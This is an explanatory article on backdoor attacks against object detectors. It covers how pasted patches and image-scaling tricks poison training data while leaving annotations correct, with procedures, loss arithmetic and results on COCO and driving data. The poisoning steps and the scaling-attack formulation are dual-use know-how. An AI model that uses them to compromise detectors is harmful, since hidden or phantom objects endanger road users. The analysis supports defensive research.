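# Backdoors in object detectors that leave every bounding box correct

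## What is a clean-annotation backdoor in an object detector?

An object detector is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a list of rectangular boxes, each with a class name and a confidence score. Driver-assistance systems and surveillance cameras use such programs. Developers train detectors on large collections of images in which annotators have drawn a box around every object of interest and named its class. These boxes and class names are the image's annotation.

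A backdoor is a behaviour that a network learns in training and shows only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is in the input. The network performs normally on ordinary images, so a routine accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method for image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture. The attacker stamps a small patch on some training pictures and gives those pictures a false label. The detector version of this method falsifies boxes, so it is a label-changing, or "dirty-label", attack. In a clean-annotation attack, the attacker alters some training images but leaves every box and class as a careful annotator would write it. For classifiers, the usual term is "clean-label".

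### How a detector learns from boxes

Accurate boxes can teach a detector something false, largely because of how training treats the parts of an image that have no box.

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced a two-stage detector that is still a standard target in attack papers. Its first stage places candidate rectangles, called anchors, across the whole image. Each position has nine anchors (three sizes in three shapes), and an image typically has about 2,400 positions, which gives more than 20,000 anchors. For each anchor, the network outputs an objectness score, which estimates the probability that the anchor contains an object of any class.

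Training labels each anchor it uses according to its overlap with the annotated boxes. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two rectangles share divided by the area they cover together. An anchor counts as "object" if its IoU with some box exceeds 0.7, or if no other anchor fits that box better. It counts as "background" if its IoU is below 0.3 for every box. Training ignores the anchors in between. The common shorthand that everything without a box is background is therefore nearly right, but it overlooks these partly overlapping anchors.

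With *y* = 1 for an object anchor, *y* = 0 for a background anchor and *p* for the objectness score, the loss that training minimises is roughly

loss = average of log-loss(*p*, *y*) + weighted average of *y* × (error in the box's position and size)

The factor *y* is zero for background anchors, which removes the second term because there is no box to fit. Their loss is then −log(1 − *p*), which is close to zero when the score *p* is low and about 2.3 when it is 0.9. Training samples 256 anchors from each image. At most half are object anchors, and the rest are background.

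The second stage takes the most promising regions and assigns each a class, with "background" as one of the options. *Bootstrapping Face Detection with Hard Negative Examples* (2016) describes the usual rule, which treats a region with IoU above 0.5 as an example of the object and a region with less overlap as an example of background. Fast R-CNN, the predecessor whose classifier Faster R-CNN reuses, took background examples only from regions with an IoU of at least 0.1. Under that convention, a patch of empty sky far from any object trains the first stage but may never reach the second.

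The other main family of detectors works in a single pass. *You Only Look Once* (YOLO; Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) resizes the image to 448 × 448 pixels and divides it into a 7 × 7 grid. The cell that contains an object's centre detects that object. Each cell predicts two boxes, each with a confidence *C*, defined as the probability of an object times the IoU between the predicted and the true box. In a cell without an object, the target confidence is zero, and each predicted box adds 0.5 × *C*² to the loss. The weight is 0.5 because empty cells are so numerous that at full weight they often overpowered the cells with objects and could make training diverge.

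In both designs, a region without a box is a training example of background. In *Attacking by Aligning*, Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023) call this separation of object from background an inherent property of detectors and exploit it by pasting patches into the background. A trained detector reports only boxes whose confidence exceeds a threshold, so an attacker can remove an object from the output by pushing its score below that threshold.

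### What the attacker wants

Backdoor attacks in this literature have three recurring goals. In a disappearance attack, the detector misses an object that carries the trigger. In a generation attack, it reports an object of a chosen class where only the trigger is present. In a misclassification attack, it keeps the object's box but assigns it a class the attacker chose. *ODPure* (2026), a recent paper on defences, still uses these categories, abbreviated ODA, OGA and OMA.

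On a road, a car may hit a pedestrian who vanishes from the detector's output, and a phantom pedestrian on a motorway may cause emergency braking at speed. Disappearance can be targeted (only objects of one class vanish) or untargeted (any object with the trigger vanishes). It is closely related to misclassification. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) point out in *BadDet+* that most detectors treat background either as an explicit class or as the case where every class scores low, so under the usual classification loss a vanished object is an object misclassified as background.

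### How researchers score an attack

An attacker wants the detector to stay accurate on clean images and to misbehave on triggered ones, and each half has its own number.

Mean average precision (mAP) measures a detector's accuracy on clean images. A reported box is right if its class matches an annotated object and its IoU with that object's box passes a threshold. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right, and recall is the share of annotated objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. The area under the curve of precision against recall is the average precision for one class, and mAP is the mean over classes. The score depends heavily on the IoU threshold. On COCO, a standard benchmark with about 118,000 training images, mAP is conventionally averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. In one published comparison,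 the same clean Faster R-CNN scores 58.1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 37.4 on the averaged measure, so mAP figures from different papers are often not comparable.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test triggers that produce the attacker's intended result. For disappearance, Cheng and colleagues divide the number of vanished boxes by the number of triggers they placed. They place triggers only on objects that the same model detects correctly without one. Because a trigger can also hide an object by covering it, each object must be at least five times as wide and as tall as the trigger. They then repeat the test on a clean model, whose rate should be near zero.

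The poison rate is the fraction of training images that the attacker alters. An image with five pasted triggers counts the same as an image with one.

### Attacks that change the boxes

Clean-annotation attacks followed cruder ones. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) presented four attacks on detectors that edit the annotation along with the image. *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022) added a fifth at about the same time.

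| Attack | Where the trigger goes | What the attacker does to the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Generation (Chan and colleagues) | A random spot in the image | Adds a box of the target class round the trigger |
| Regional misclassification (Chan and colleagues) | Top-left corner of each box of another class | Keeps the coordinates, changes the class to the target |
| Global misclassification (Chan and colleagues) | Top-left corner of the whole image | Changes every box in the image to the target class |
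| Disappearance (Chan and colleagues) | Top-left corner of each box of the target class | Deletes those boxes |
| Untargeted disappearance (Luo and colleagues) | Centre of randomly chosen objects of any class | Sets the box's width and height to zero |

Chan and colleagues used a small chessboard pattern as the trigger and "person" as the target class, and tested Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 on COCO and the smaller PASCAL VOC dataset. Generation worked on more than 95% of triggers in every combination of detector and dataset, while disappearance succeeded 55% to 80% of the time. They attribute this to the network having to learn to cancel an object's own features for disappearance, whereas for generation it only has to recognise the trigger. Clean models missed fewer than 5% of objects carrying the same patch, so covering the object explains little of the effect. These attacks take little skill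 to run because the open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) includes all four, with a worked notebook.

Luo and colleagues used a white square covering 1% of the object's box. On triggered test images, the backdoored Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 20.1 at the 0.5 threshold, against 55.3 for a clean model. On clean images, its mAP was 36.9, against 37.4 for the clean model. The drop on triggered images is strong evidence that the attack disrupted detection, but weaker evidence that it made objects vanish. Dunnett and colleagues found many duplicate detections and phantom boxes near the target in this attack's output, which also lower average precision. They suspect that the zero-size boxes cause these extra detections.

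Researchers disagree about how easily a reviewer would notice altered annotations. Chan and colleagues' generation attack leaves a "person" box of 30 × 60 pixels around a tiny chessboard, perhaps on an empty road, and their disappearance attack leaves clearly visible people without boxes. Cheng and colleagues argue that an inspector can see that the annotations don't match the objects in the picture, and *ShrinkBox* (2025) calls such edits "strikingly detectable" by manual or automated inspection. Luo and colleagues argue that the missing boxes in their own attack may go unnoticed because annotators often miss a few anyway, especially in crowded scenes.

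Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues tested this on human reviewers. Luo and colleagues' argument is reasonable for crowded street scenes but much weaker for a picture of a single bear with no box. Their implementation also leaves boxes of zero area, which a one-line script can find. Deleting the boxes outright would avoid that. The chance of detection also depends on how many images are altered. Chan and colleagues altered 10% to 30% of images in their main experiments, and Luo and colleagues altered 5%. A reviewer who opens twenty images at random has about a 1% chance of opening no altered images if 20% are altered, and a 36% chance if 5% are.

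Other attackers have looked for label changes that are harder to spot. *ShrinkBox* removes no boxes and changes no classes, but it shrinks the boxes around triggered objects so that software that estimates distance from the detector's box sizes will overestimate how far away those objects are. It reached a success rate of 96.4% on a recent YOLO model. It is still a label-changing attack because the boxes no longer fit the objects.

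### What the attacker controls

In the strict clean-annotation setting, which Cheng and colleagues adopt, the attacker may alter a certain share of the training images and nothing else. The attacker cannot write to the annotation files, does not know which detector the victim will train or how, and has no part in the training. (The attacker may still read the annotations. Cheng and colleagues' procedure needs the existing boxes in order to keep its pasted patches out of them.)

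Chan and colleagues and Luo and colleagues likewise assume an attacker who does not control training, but they allow the attacker to change labels. *Mirage* (2026), a paper on detectors that work from laser scans, explains that such an attacker can forge annotations so that the model learns the link between trigger and target directly in training. An attacker who can change only the images has to find a link that the model will learn from correct boxes.

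Some threat models give the attacker more or different powers. Dunnett and colleagues let the attacker modify the training process. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the victim outsources only the annotation work and the attacker acts through the labels, which is nearly the reverse of the clean-annotation case.

An attacker could plausibly control training images but not their annotations wherever a developer gathers pictures from strangers. *TransCAB* (2022) lists web-crawled images, volunteer contributions, outsourced data work and a malicious insider as possible routes for an attack. If the developer has trusted annotators draw the boxes, the attacker can't change the labels but can still supply poisoned images.

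### Three things "correct" can mean

Papers in this area speak of correct annotations and do not always mean the same thing.

One meaning of "clean-annotation" is that the annotation file is unchanged. This is the core of Cheng and colleagues' definition, but they also require the number of objects visible in the image to match the number in the file. The second condition is necessary because an attacker could paste a pedestrian onto an empty pavement without editing the file, which would then be wrong because it has no box for that pedestrian.

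So a better test of correctness is whether the boxes match what a person sees. The dataset's list of classes determines whether a pasted pattern needs a box. A square of random noise doesn't need one, and neither does a picture of a watermelon if the dataset has no watermelon class.

Boxes that are correct for the original image may also fail to match the image the network receives. Software usually shrinks an image before training and scales the boxes with it, so the boxes should still be correct. An image-scaling attack breaks that assumption by using a large picture that turns into a different one when shrunk.

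The pasted patches of Cheng and colleagues satisfy all three conditions. Attacks that optimise a trigger to carry the features of a class should too, provided they change only pixels and add no recognisable object. *TransCAB* satisfies only the condition that annotations agree with what a person sees. Its attacker supplies both the images and the annotations, which are correct at full size, but resizing the images makes a person appear who has no box or whose box has the wrong class. A curator who audits the full-size images would find nothing to correct, even though the network trains on annotations as false as those in BadDet. The attacks of Chan and colleagues and of Luo and colleagues satisfy none of the conditions.

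None of these conditions requires the image to look natural. In their main disappearance experiments, Cheng and colleagues paste five opaque squares of noise into each altered image, and a reviewer who checks the pixels as well as the boxes might well find them suspicious.

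## How can pasting a patch, and changing no box, hide an object or invent one?

Where an attacker pastes a patch determines what the detector learns about it, because training already assigns a target to nearly every part of an image. Training treats the region under a patch as background if the patch is on empty pavement, and as a hair dryer if it is on a correctly boxed hair dryer. Cheng and colleagues used the first association for a disappearance attack, which hides objects, and the second for a generation attack, which invents them. They tested both on four detectors trained on COCO. The "aligning" in their title refers to choosing a placement that uses an association the detector forms anyway, so the attacker doesn't need to force a false one.

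### Scattering patches where there is no box

The disappearance attack uses only the background. The attacker takes a share of the training images and pastes several copies of a small pattern into each, away from every annotated object. In the main experiments the pattern is a 4 × 4 block of random noise, enlarged by interpolation. For each image, the procedure runs like this:

1. Draw a random point and take it as the top-left corner of a patch.
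2. Compare that patch with the annotated boxes and with the patches already in the image. If it touches any of them, discard the point and draw again.
3. Otherwise, blend the patch into the picture: new pixel = (1 − α) × old pixel + α × patch pixel. The blending ratio α is 1 for an opaque patch and 0.5 for one that the scene half shows through.
4. Repeat until the image holds the planned number of patches, which is five in the main experiments.

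Cheng and colleagues keep the patches outside the boxes to protect the detector's accuracy on clean images. This also helps the backdoor, because a patch inside a dog's box would give the network an example of a dog with the patch, which is the opposite of what the attacker wants it to learn.

The published pseudocode has two flaws. The overlap check loops over as many boxes as there are patches to place, so as printed it would compare a patch with only the first five boxes in a crowded image. This is presumably a slip, since the text rules out overlap with any box. The pseudocode also never terminates on an image whose boxes fill the frame, so an attacker trying to poison every image would have to skip such images.

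At test time the attacker puts the patch at the centre of an object, and the detector should then fail to report that object. The object can be of any class, because the scattered patches never appeared on an object during training and so aren't tied to a class. The label-changing disappearance attack of Chan and colleagues works on only one chosen class.

### What the loss does with a patch on an empty wall

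In an empty cell, the original YOLO penalizes confidence *C* by 0.5 × *C*², whose derivative is *C*. Training therefore pushes the score down strongly where confidence is wrongly high, and more weakly as the score approaches zero.

Cheng and colleagues quote this term to justify the attack, but they attacked later versions of YOLO. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) describes a detector that learns its objectness score by logistic regression, for which the usual loss on an empty region is −log(1 − *C*). The change makes little difference here, because the derivative of the new loss with respect to the network's raw output, the log-odds of *C*, is again *C*. YOLOv3 also assigns each annotated object to a single "prior", a preset box shape that serves as an anchor. A prior without an object contributes only to the objectness loss, not to the class or coordinate loss. Training ignores a prior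 that overlaps an object by more than 0.5 but is not the best match.

There are many of these empty examples. *Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection* (2019) reports that YOLOv3 predicts 120,960 boxes for an image of 1024 × 1920 pixels. If the image is a street scene with ten annotated cars, ten of those predictions are matched to a car, and nearly all the others have "no object" as their target. Predictions at five patches pasted on the road and the walls would also have that target.

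### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that evidence for an object adds up on the log-odds scale, where 0 means 50% confidence. Real networks don't combine evidence this simply, but the arithmetic shows how the attack can work. The figures below are made up.

Suppose a training image has a patch on a blank wall, and early in training the detector gives that spot a confidence of 0.60. No box is there, so the target is 0 and the loss is −ln(1 − 0.60) = 0.92. (The older squared-error term would give 0.5 × 0.60² = 0.18.) Training on many such images lowers the confidence to 0.02. On the log-odds scale, the score goes from 0.4 to −3.9, a drop of 4.3.

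Later, somebody sticks the patch on a dog that the detector would normally report with a confidence of 0.90, or 2.2 in log-odds. If the patch lowers the log-odds by the full 4.3, the dog's confidence falls to 0.11, or −2.1 in log-odds. A detector that reports only boxes above 0.25 then leaves the dog out.

| Situation | Log-odds | Confidence | Target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on a wall, early in training | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.92 |
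| Patch on a wall, late in training | −3.9 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Dog without the patch, at test time | 2.2 | 0.90 | none | none |
| Dog with the patch, at test time | −2.1 | 0.11 | none | none |

The example assumes that the network learns to tie the whole change in score to the patch. If it tied half of the change to the texture of the wall, the patch would lower the dog's score by only about 2.15, leaving a confidence of 0.51, and the detector would still report the dog. Placing the patch at random helps the attacker avoid this, because across thousands of images the patch appears on walls, grass, water and sky, and is the only thing those spots share.

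### Why the patch would outweigh a dog

The poisoned images never show the patch on an annotated object. A network that ignored the patch would fit them just as well, since an empty wall should get a low score with or without it. The data therefore don't force the network to learn that a patched dog should go undetected. In a label-changing attack, by contrast, a patched dog has no box while other dogs have theirs, so the network can fit both only by using the patch or memorising the picture.

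Cheng and colleagues attribute the effect to a learned association between patch and background, and their results show that this association forms. They don't explain why it should override the evidence of an actual object, but two things probably contribute.

One possible explanation is timing. At the start of training, the network can't yet tell walls from objects, so it gives empty regions scores that are too high. A pattern that always marks an empty spot gives it an easy way to lower them. This fits a result in the paper's appendix, where YOLOv3 was tested after every epoch (one pass through the training data) and the disappearance attack already had a very high success rate after the first. If this explanation is right, poisoned images should work less well on a detector that has already finished learning from clean ones, but the paper did not test this.

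Background also includes many objects. COCO has 80 classes, and training treats everything else in a picture, including trees and lamp posts, as background. A randomly placed patch will often land on something that looks like an object. It may even land on a real object that the annotators forgot to box, which would give the attacker the training example they want, a patched object with no box. So some of the scattered patches are probably on regions with fairly high scores, which the loss can lower a lot.

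### What happens in Faster R-CNN

When Ren and colleagues train the first stage of Faster R-CNN, they drop the anchors that cross the edge of the image, which leaves about 6,000. They then sample 256 of these per image, and when an image has few objects, nearly all 256 are background anchors. Any given anchor over a patch therefore has roughly a 4% chance of being sampled each time the image is used in training. But a patch lies inside many overlapping anchors, so the sample will usually include some of them.

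Cheng and colleagues argue that at test time the patch makes the first stage treat the object's region as background, so the region never reaches the second stage and no box can result. This doesn't necessarily follow, because the first stage ranks regions rather than rejecting them outright. In the original design, it passes up to 300 of the best-scoring proposals per image to the second stage. In a picture with five objects, a dog whose score has dropped may still be among those 300.

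Ren and colleagues found that the second stage does almost as well without the first stage's scores, provided it receives many proposals. When they ignored the scores and passed on 1,000 proposals chosen at random, accuracy on PASCAL VOC was 55.8, against 56.3 for the 1,000 best-ranked. The scores mattered a great deal with only 100 proposals, where accuracy was 44.6 for random ones and 55.1 for the best-ranked.

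A reliable disappearance attack on Faster R-CNN may therefore also have to work on the second stage, which can classify a region as background. The second stage has less chance to learn about the patch, because under the original training convention a patch far from any object seldom reaches it. This may partly explain why Faster R-CNN resisted the disappearance attack more than the YOLO models did, but no experiment has separated the effects of the two stages.

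Cheng and colleagues drew heat maps of the objectness scores in clean and backdoored detectors, using the same pictures with and without patches. In the backdoored YOLOv3, the map from the coarsest of the model's three output grids shows much lower confidence over an object when the object carries the patch. In Faster R-CNN, the first stage's foreground score drops in the same way. For the generation attack, the maps show high scores at a patch on empty background. The maps support the mechanism for the first stage, but they cover only chosen pictures, with no average over the test set, and don't cover the second stage.

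### Planting evidence for a class

For the generation attack, the attacker picks a target class, hair dryers in the main experiment, and pastes the patch at the centre of correctly boxed objects of that class. Every box still surrounds a hair dryer and has the right label, and the picture contains nothing that needs a new box.

In YOLO, Redmon and colleagues apply the class loss only in cells with an object, so a patch at the centre of the hair dryer falls in the one cell trained to predict both that an object is present and that it is a hair dryer. In Faster R-CNN, the patch lies inside the anchors that count as positive examples. Both networks can lower their loss by treating the patch as a sign of a hair dryer.

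At test time the attacker places the patch on empty background, and the detector should draw a hair dryer box around it. Cheng and colleagues count an attempt only if the same model predicts no box there in the unpatched picture. They check each patch once for a box of the target class, so several boxes around one patch count as at most one success.

This attack has an easier job than the disappearance attack. An empty road offers no competing evidence, whereas a dog does.

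### Why no annotation has to be wrong

An image classifier has one label per picture, so an attacker who can't edit labels can choose which pictures get the patch, but the patch is always paired with the label of the whole picture. A detector has a training target for each of thousands of regions in a picture. The annotator writes only a handful of these targets, and training software derives the rest from the boxes, mostly by assigning "background" to regions far enough from every box.

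An attacker who chooses where to paste a patch also chooses its label, which can be "background" or any class visible in the image. The label is correct in each case, because the pavement under a patch contains nothing that the dataset has a name for, and a hair dryer under a patch is still a hair dryer. A careful annotator who rechecked the poisoned images would draw the same boxes.

Hiding an object takes no forged label because a vanished object is in effect one misclassified as background, which annotators never label. Treated as a class, background has by far the most training examples and appears in almost every image. Someone proofreading the annotation files can check each box but has no background labels to check.

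Developers can't avoid the problem by leaving empty regions out of training, because the detector learns from those regions to give background low scores. Without them, it would report boxes everywhere. YOLO's designers halved the weight of empty cells but kept them in the loss.

### Results on COCO

Cheng and colleagues trained four detectors: YOLOv3, YOLOv8 (a 2023 member of the same family), Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based DETR. They tested each on COCO's 5,000 validation images. All figures in the table are percentages. The clean-model columns show how often the same patches "succeeded" on a detector without a backdoor.

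| Detector | Disappearance ASR | Same test, clean model | Generation ASR | Same test, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 93.5 | 6.6 | 99.1 | 0 |
| YOLOv8 | 85.9 | 2.5 | 96.3 | 0 |
| DETR | 50.7 | 1.6 | 94.2 | 0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 77.0 | 2.5 | 91.9 | 0.4 |

A noise patch on the middle of an object hides it from a YOLOv3 trained on clean data about one time in fifteen, and from the other clean detectors less often. Clean detectors also almost never report a hair dryer where there is only a noise patch. Covering the object or confusing the detector therefore explains very little of the effect, and the poisoned training data must explain the rest.

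The detectors are harder to compare in the disappearance column because the attacker altered 10% of the images for the two YOLO models and all of them for DETR and Faster R-CNN. Even with every image altered, the attack succeeded less often on DETR and Faster R-CNN than on the YOLO models, and about half the time on DETR.

DETR's design may explain the gap. It has no grid or anchors. It makes a fixed number of predictions for the whole image, matches one to each annotated object, and trains the rest to predict "no object". These leftover predictions aren't tied to particular places in the image, so a patch on an empty wall may have no prediction of its own to train. The generation attack avoids this problem because a patched hair dryer always has a matching prediction, and it worked on DETR 94.2% of the time. Cheng and colleagues don't discuss the gap, so this explanation is a guess.

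Accuracy on clean images barely moved:

| Detector | mAP, clean training | mAP, disappearance backdoor | mAP, generation backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 44.3 | 43.6 | 43.4 |
| YOLOv8 | 53.9 | 53.6 | 53.4 |
| DETR | 39.9 | 39.1 | 39.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 40.3 | 40.1 | 40.2 |

The largest loss is 0.9 points, and a developer who trained only the poisoned model would have no clean model's score for comparison. The backdoors also worked on a separate set of driving images and persisted after further training on clean data.

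The disappearance figures apply to fairly large objects. Each object's box must be at least five times as wide and as tall as the patch, so the patch never covers more than 4% of the box. With the ablations' default patch of 30 × 30 pixels, every object tested is at least 150 pixels on each side, much larger than a distant pedestrian. The patch was also the same size in testing as in training, and Dunnett and colleagues measured much lower success when they scaled the patch to the object.

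The position of the patch also favoured the attack. Cheng and colleagues always put the test patch at the object's centre, and the original YOLO design predicts each object from the grid cell that contains its centre.

### Smaller, fainter and more ordinary patches

Cheng and colleagues then varied the attack settings one at a time, apparently on YOLOv3, since the default settings reproduce that model's generation result. The default was an opaque 30 × 30 pixel noise patch, with hair dryer as the target class for generation and five patches per image for disappearance.

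| What changed | Setting | Disappearance ASR | Generation ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch size (pixels) | 30 × 30 | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| | 20 × 20 | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| | 10 × 10 | 97.9 | 86.0 |
| Pattern | Noise | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| | Copyright mark | 99.4 | 93.5 |
| | Melon | 96.8 | 95.1 |
| Blending ratio | 100% | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| | 80% | 98.3 | 99.7 |
| | 50% | 98.7 | 95.3 |
| Patches per image | 5 | 99.5 | – |
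| | 2 | 98.8 | – |
| | 1 | 99.3 | – |
| Target class | Hair dryer | – | 99.1 |
| | Toaster | – | 98.3 |
| | Scissors | – | 99.6 |

The copyright mark is probably the most worrying entry. A reviewer who would question a square of random noise might well accept a small watermark, since many pictures on the web carry one. The mark made objects disappear almost exactly as well as noise did, and was less than six points worse at generating them. A half-transparent patch worked nearly as well as an opaque one, and one patch per image worked as well as five.

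The disappearance column gives only limited evidence of how much each setting matters. Those runs poisoned every training image, which is the most favorable setting for the attacker, and weakened only one ingredient at a time. Every result was within three points of the maximum, so differences between settings would be hard to see. An attacker who wanted to go unnoticed would use one small, faint patch in a small share of the images, and the table has no run that combines these choices.

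The five-times rule applies to each patch size, so the 30 × 30 patch was tested only on objects of at least 150 pixels a side, while the 10 × 10 patch was tested on objects from 50 pixels upward. Because the smaller patch was tested on a wider range of object sizes, its 97.9% success rate is a stronger result than the two nearly equal numbers suggest.

The generation attack fell to 86.0% when the patch shrank to 10 × 10 pixels. At that size, the cells of the 4 × 4 pattern are only two or three pixels wide, and perhaps too little of the pattern survives the network's first layers to identify a class. But lost detail can't fully explain the drop, because the disappearance attack used the same patch and didn't decline in the same way.

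Clean mAP in these runs ranged from 42.1 to 43.7, compared with 44.3 for the clean model. The variation follows no clear order. For generation, the smallest patch had the highest mAP and the middle size had the lowest. Much of it may be ordinary variation between training runs, which would also make differences of a fraction of a point in the main results hard to interpret.

### One model, two patterns

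In another run, Cheng and colleagues planted both backdoors in one model. A copyright mark on an object was meant to hide it, and a noise patch on the background was meant to produce an object. The mark succeeded 92.0% of the time and the noise patch 98.7%, close to YOLOv3's results with one backdoor at a time.

One pattern suppressed detections while another created them in the same model, which would be unlikely if the patches worked simply by being odd and distracting. The main experiments also count against that explanation, because they used a noise patch in both attacks and changed only its placement in the training images. A detector trained with the noise on empty ground later missed objects that carried it, while one trained with the noise on hair dryers later detected hair dryers where there were none.

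### Why generation took longer to learn

On YOLOv3, the disappearance attack succeeded very often after the first epoch, while the generation attack's success rate took somewhat longer to rise.

Cheng and colleagues suspect that a network learns to associate the patch with background more easily than with an object class. Much background consists of simple textures such as brick, clear sky or calm water, which a network learns easily. An effective trigger is also easy to learn, so the network readily groups the patch with the background. Recognising a hair dryer takes more abstract features, which have less in common with a square of noise.

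That may be true, but the two attacks also differed in how many patches they added to the training data. Under the main settings, the disappearance attack altered 10% of 118,000 images and put five patches in each, which makes about 59,000 patches per epoch. The generation attack altered only the images with hair dryers, about 190 images or 0.16% of the total. Each epoch thus included roughly three hundred times as many background patches as hair dryer patches. This difference could explain a slower start for generation even if both associations were equally easy to learn. An experiment with equal numbers of patches could distinguish the two explanations, but Cheng and colleagues did not run one.

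The detectors learned generation more slowly, but by the end of training it had the higher success rate on all four, by more than forty percentage points on DETR. About 190 altered images were enough to reach a 99.1% success rate on YOLOv3.

### The classes it worked on were rare

That small number comes from the choice of target. Cheng and colleagues poisoned every object of the target class, and they note that this keeps the poison rate low because few images contain one. The other two targets, toasters and scissors, are also scarce in COCO, though they give a count only for hair dryers. But they motivate the attack with the danger of a phantom person on a motorway, and people appear in a large share of COCO images. An attacker who used the same method with people as the target would have to alter all of those images.

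An attacker could patch only some of the people, but whether that would work is an open question. Every patch would still be on a person, so it would still be perfectly reliable evidence for the class. However, the network can learn to recognise most people from the tens of thousands who are unpatched, so the patch may help it little. Hair dryers appear in only about 190 images, so a pattern that marks every one of them helps much more. The attack may do well on rare classes partly because they are hard to learn. Chan and colleagues reliably made detectors report people who weren't there, but they drew a false "person" box round each patch, so their result doesn't show whether the attack would work with correct annotations.

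Because every hair dryer in the poisoned training set carries a patch, the network could have learned to rely on the patch alone and stopped recognising ordinary hair dryers. The reported mAP would hardly reveal this, since it averages over 80 classes. If the average precision for hair dryers fell from 40 to 0, mAP would drop by half a point. The generation backdoor lowered the four models' mAP by between 0.1 and 0.9 points, and the disappearance backdoor, which does not poison hair dryers, lowered it by between 0.2 and 0.8. A separate score for hair dryers would show whether the backdoored detectors could still find one without a patch, but Cheng and colleagues give only the average.

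## How can an image match its boxes for a person but not for the network?

Anyone who studies the pixels can see the patches that Cheng and colleagues pasted. An image-scaling attack also hides the altered content, because the reviewer approves a large image but the network trains on a shrunken version that shows something different.

### Why most pixels don't count when an image shrinks

Most vision networks take images of a fixed size. YOLOv4 commonly takes images of 416, 512 or 608 pixels a side, while phone cameras produce pictures several thousand pixels wide. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Seeing is Not Believing* that NVIDIA's sample self-driving models take images of 200 × 66 pixels, and that none of the cameras NVIDIA recommends for them produces that size.

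The simplest way to shrink an image is nearest-neighbour scaling, which copies pixels at regular intervals and ignores the rest. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with a 4 × 4 image that becomes 2 × 2. The software copies four of the sixteen pixels, so an attacker can store one picture in those four and use the other twelve to make the large image look like something else.

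Most deep-learning frameworks use bilinear scaling by default. It averages neighbouring pixels, but in common implementations the averaging window stays two pixels wide however far apart the sampling points are. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a row of nine pixels shrunk to two. The first output pixel is the average of the third and fourth input pixels, and the second is a copy of the seventh. The other six input pixels have no effect on the output.

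Scaling ignores a larger share of pixels in two dimensions than in one. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) note in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* that OpenCV and TensorFlow, two widely used libraries, effectively fall back to nearest-neighbour scaling when the ratio is an odd whole number. If a picture is five times as wide and five times as tall as the network's input, the scaled image then depends on only one pixel in 25. An attacker who changes only that 4% controls everything the network receives, and because the changed pixels are scattered across the picture, a person notices at most faint noise.

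Area scaling doesn't have this flaw, because it averages all the pixels in each block with equal weight. To change the small picture, the attacker would have to change whole blocks of the large one, and a reviewer would see that.

### The attacker's optimisation problem

The attacker wants the smallest change to a large picture that makes it shrink into a chosen small one. Most papers on the subject write this as

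minimise ‖Δ‖₂² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

- *S* is the source, the large picture that the reviewer should believe in.
- Δ is the change to each pixel, so *S* + Δ is the attack image that goes into the dataset. Every pixel of it must stay in the normal range of 0 to 255.
- ‖Δ‖₂² is the sum of the squared changes. Keeping it small keeps the attack image close to the source.
- scale( ) is the exact shrinking function that the victim's software uses.
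- *T* is the target, the small picture that the network should receive.
- ‖…‖∞ is the largest error at any single pixel of the shrunken image, and ε is the error the attacker tolerates.

Suppose all nine pixels in the row are a pale 200, and the attacker wants both output pixels to be a darker 100. Lowering the third and fourth pixels by 100 each gives the right average, with a sum of squared changes of 100² + 100² = 20,000. Lowering only one of them by 200 would give the same average but a sum of 40,000, so the solver spreads the change across both. The seventh pixel has to drop by 100 alone, which brings the total to 30,000. With ε = 5, the outputs may stop at 105, and the total falls to 3 × 95² = 27,075. A larger ε therefore alters the large image slightly less but leaves the small image slightly further from the attacker's target.

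Each pixel of the shrunken image is a fixed weighted sum of original pixels, so standard quadratic programming can solve the problem. Libraries usually shrink an image horizontally and then vertically, so the attacker works in the reverse order, one column or row at a time.

The formula doesn't depend on the network, so the same attack image works against any model whose software uses the same scaling function and input size. An attacker has to know these two settings, and each has few common options. Xiao and colleagues worked them out for commercial cloud services by sending test images. Baidu's image classifier labelled one picture "Grey Wolf", with a score of 0.94, though a person sees a sheep.

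### From a hidden wolf to a hidden bend in the road

The sheep image fooled a classifier that was already trained. In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) applied the same trick to training data. They trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures, after enlarging the pictures from 32 × 32 to 256 × 256 pixels to make room for hidden content. The trigger was a black square in the corner. With 5% of the training images altered, the backdoor worked almost perfectly, and hiding the square with a scaling attack did not change the success rate. This backdoor still used false labels. In another experiment, they kept the original labels and hid a faint dog in pictures of cats so that the classifier would learn to call that dog a cat.

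Han, Xu and colleagues (2022) extended the method beyond classification in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Clean-label attacks on classifiers usually add small changes that push a picture towards another class, but a lane detector outputs the positions of lane boundaries, not classes. Han and colleagues instead hid a picture of a different road in the image.

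The trigger is a pair of traffic cones close together in the adjacent lane, one standing and one fallen. To make the network classify a left-hand bend as a right-hand bend, the attacker starts with a photograph of a road that bends right, with correct lane annotations. The attacker then adds the cones to a photograph of a road that bends left and hides it in the first photograph. A reviewer sees a right-hand bend with right-hand annotations and no cones. Shrinking the image for the network reveals the hidden photograph, so the network receives a left-hand bend with cones, annotated as a right-hand bend.

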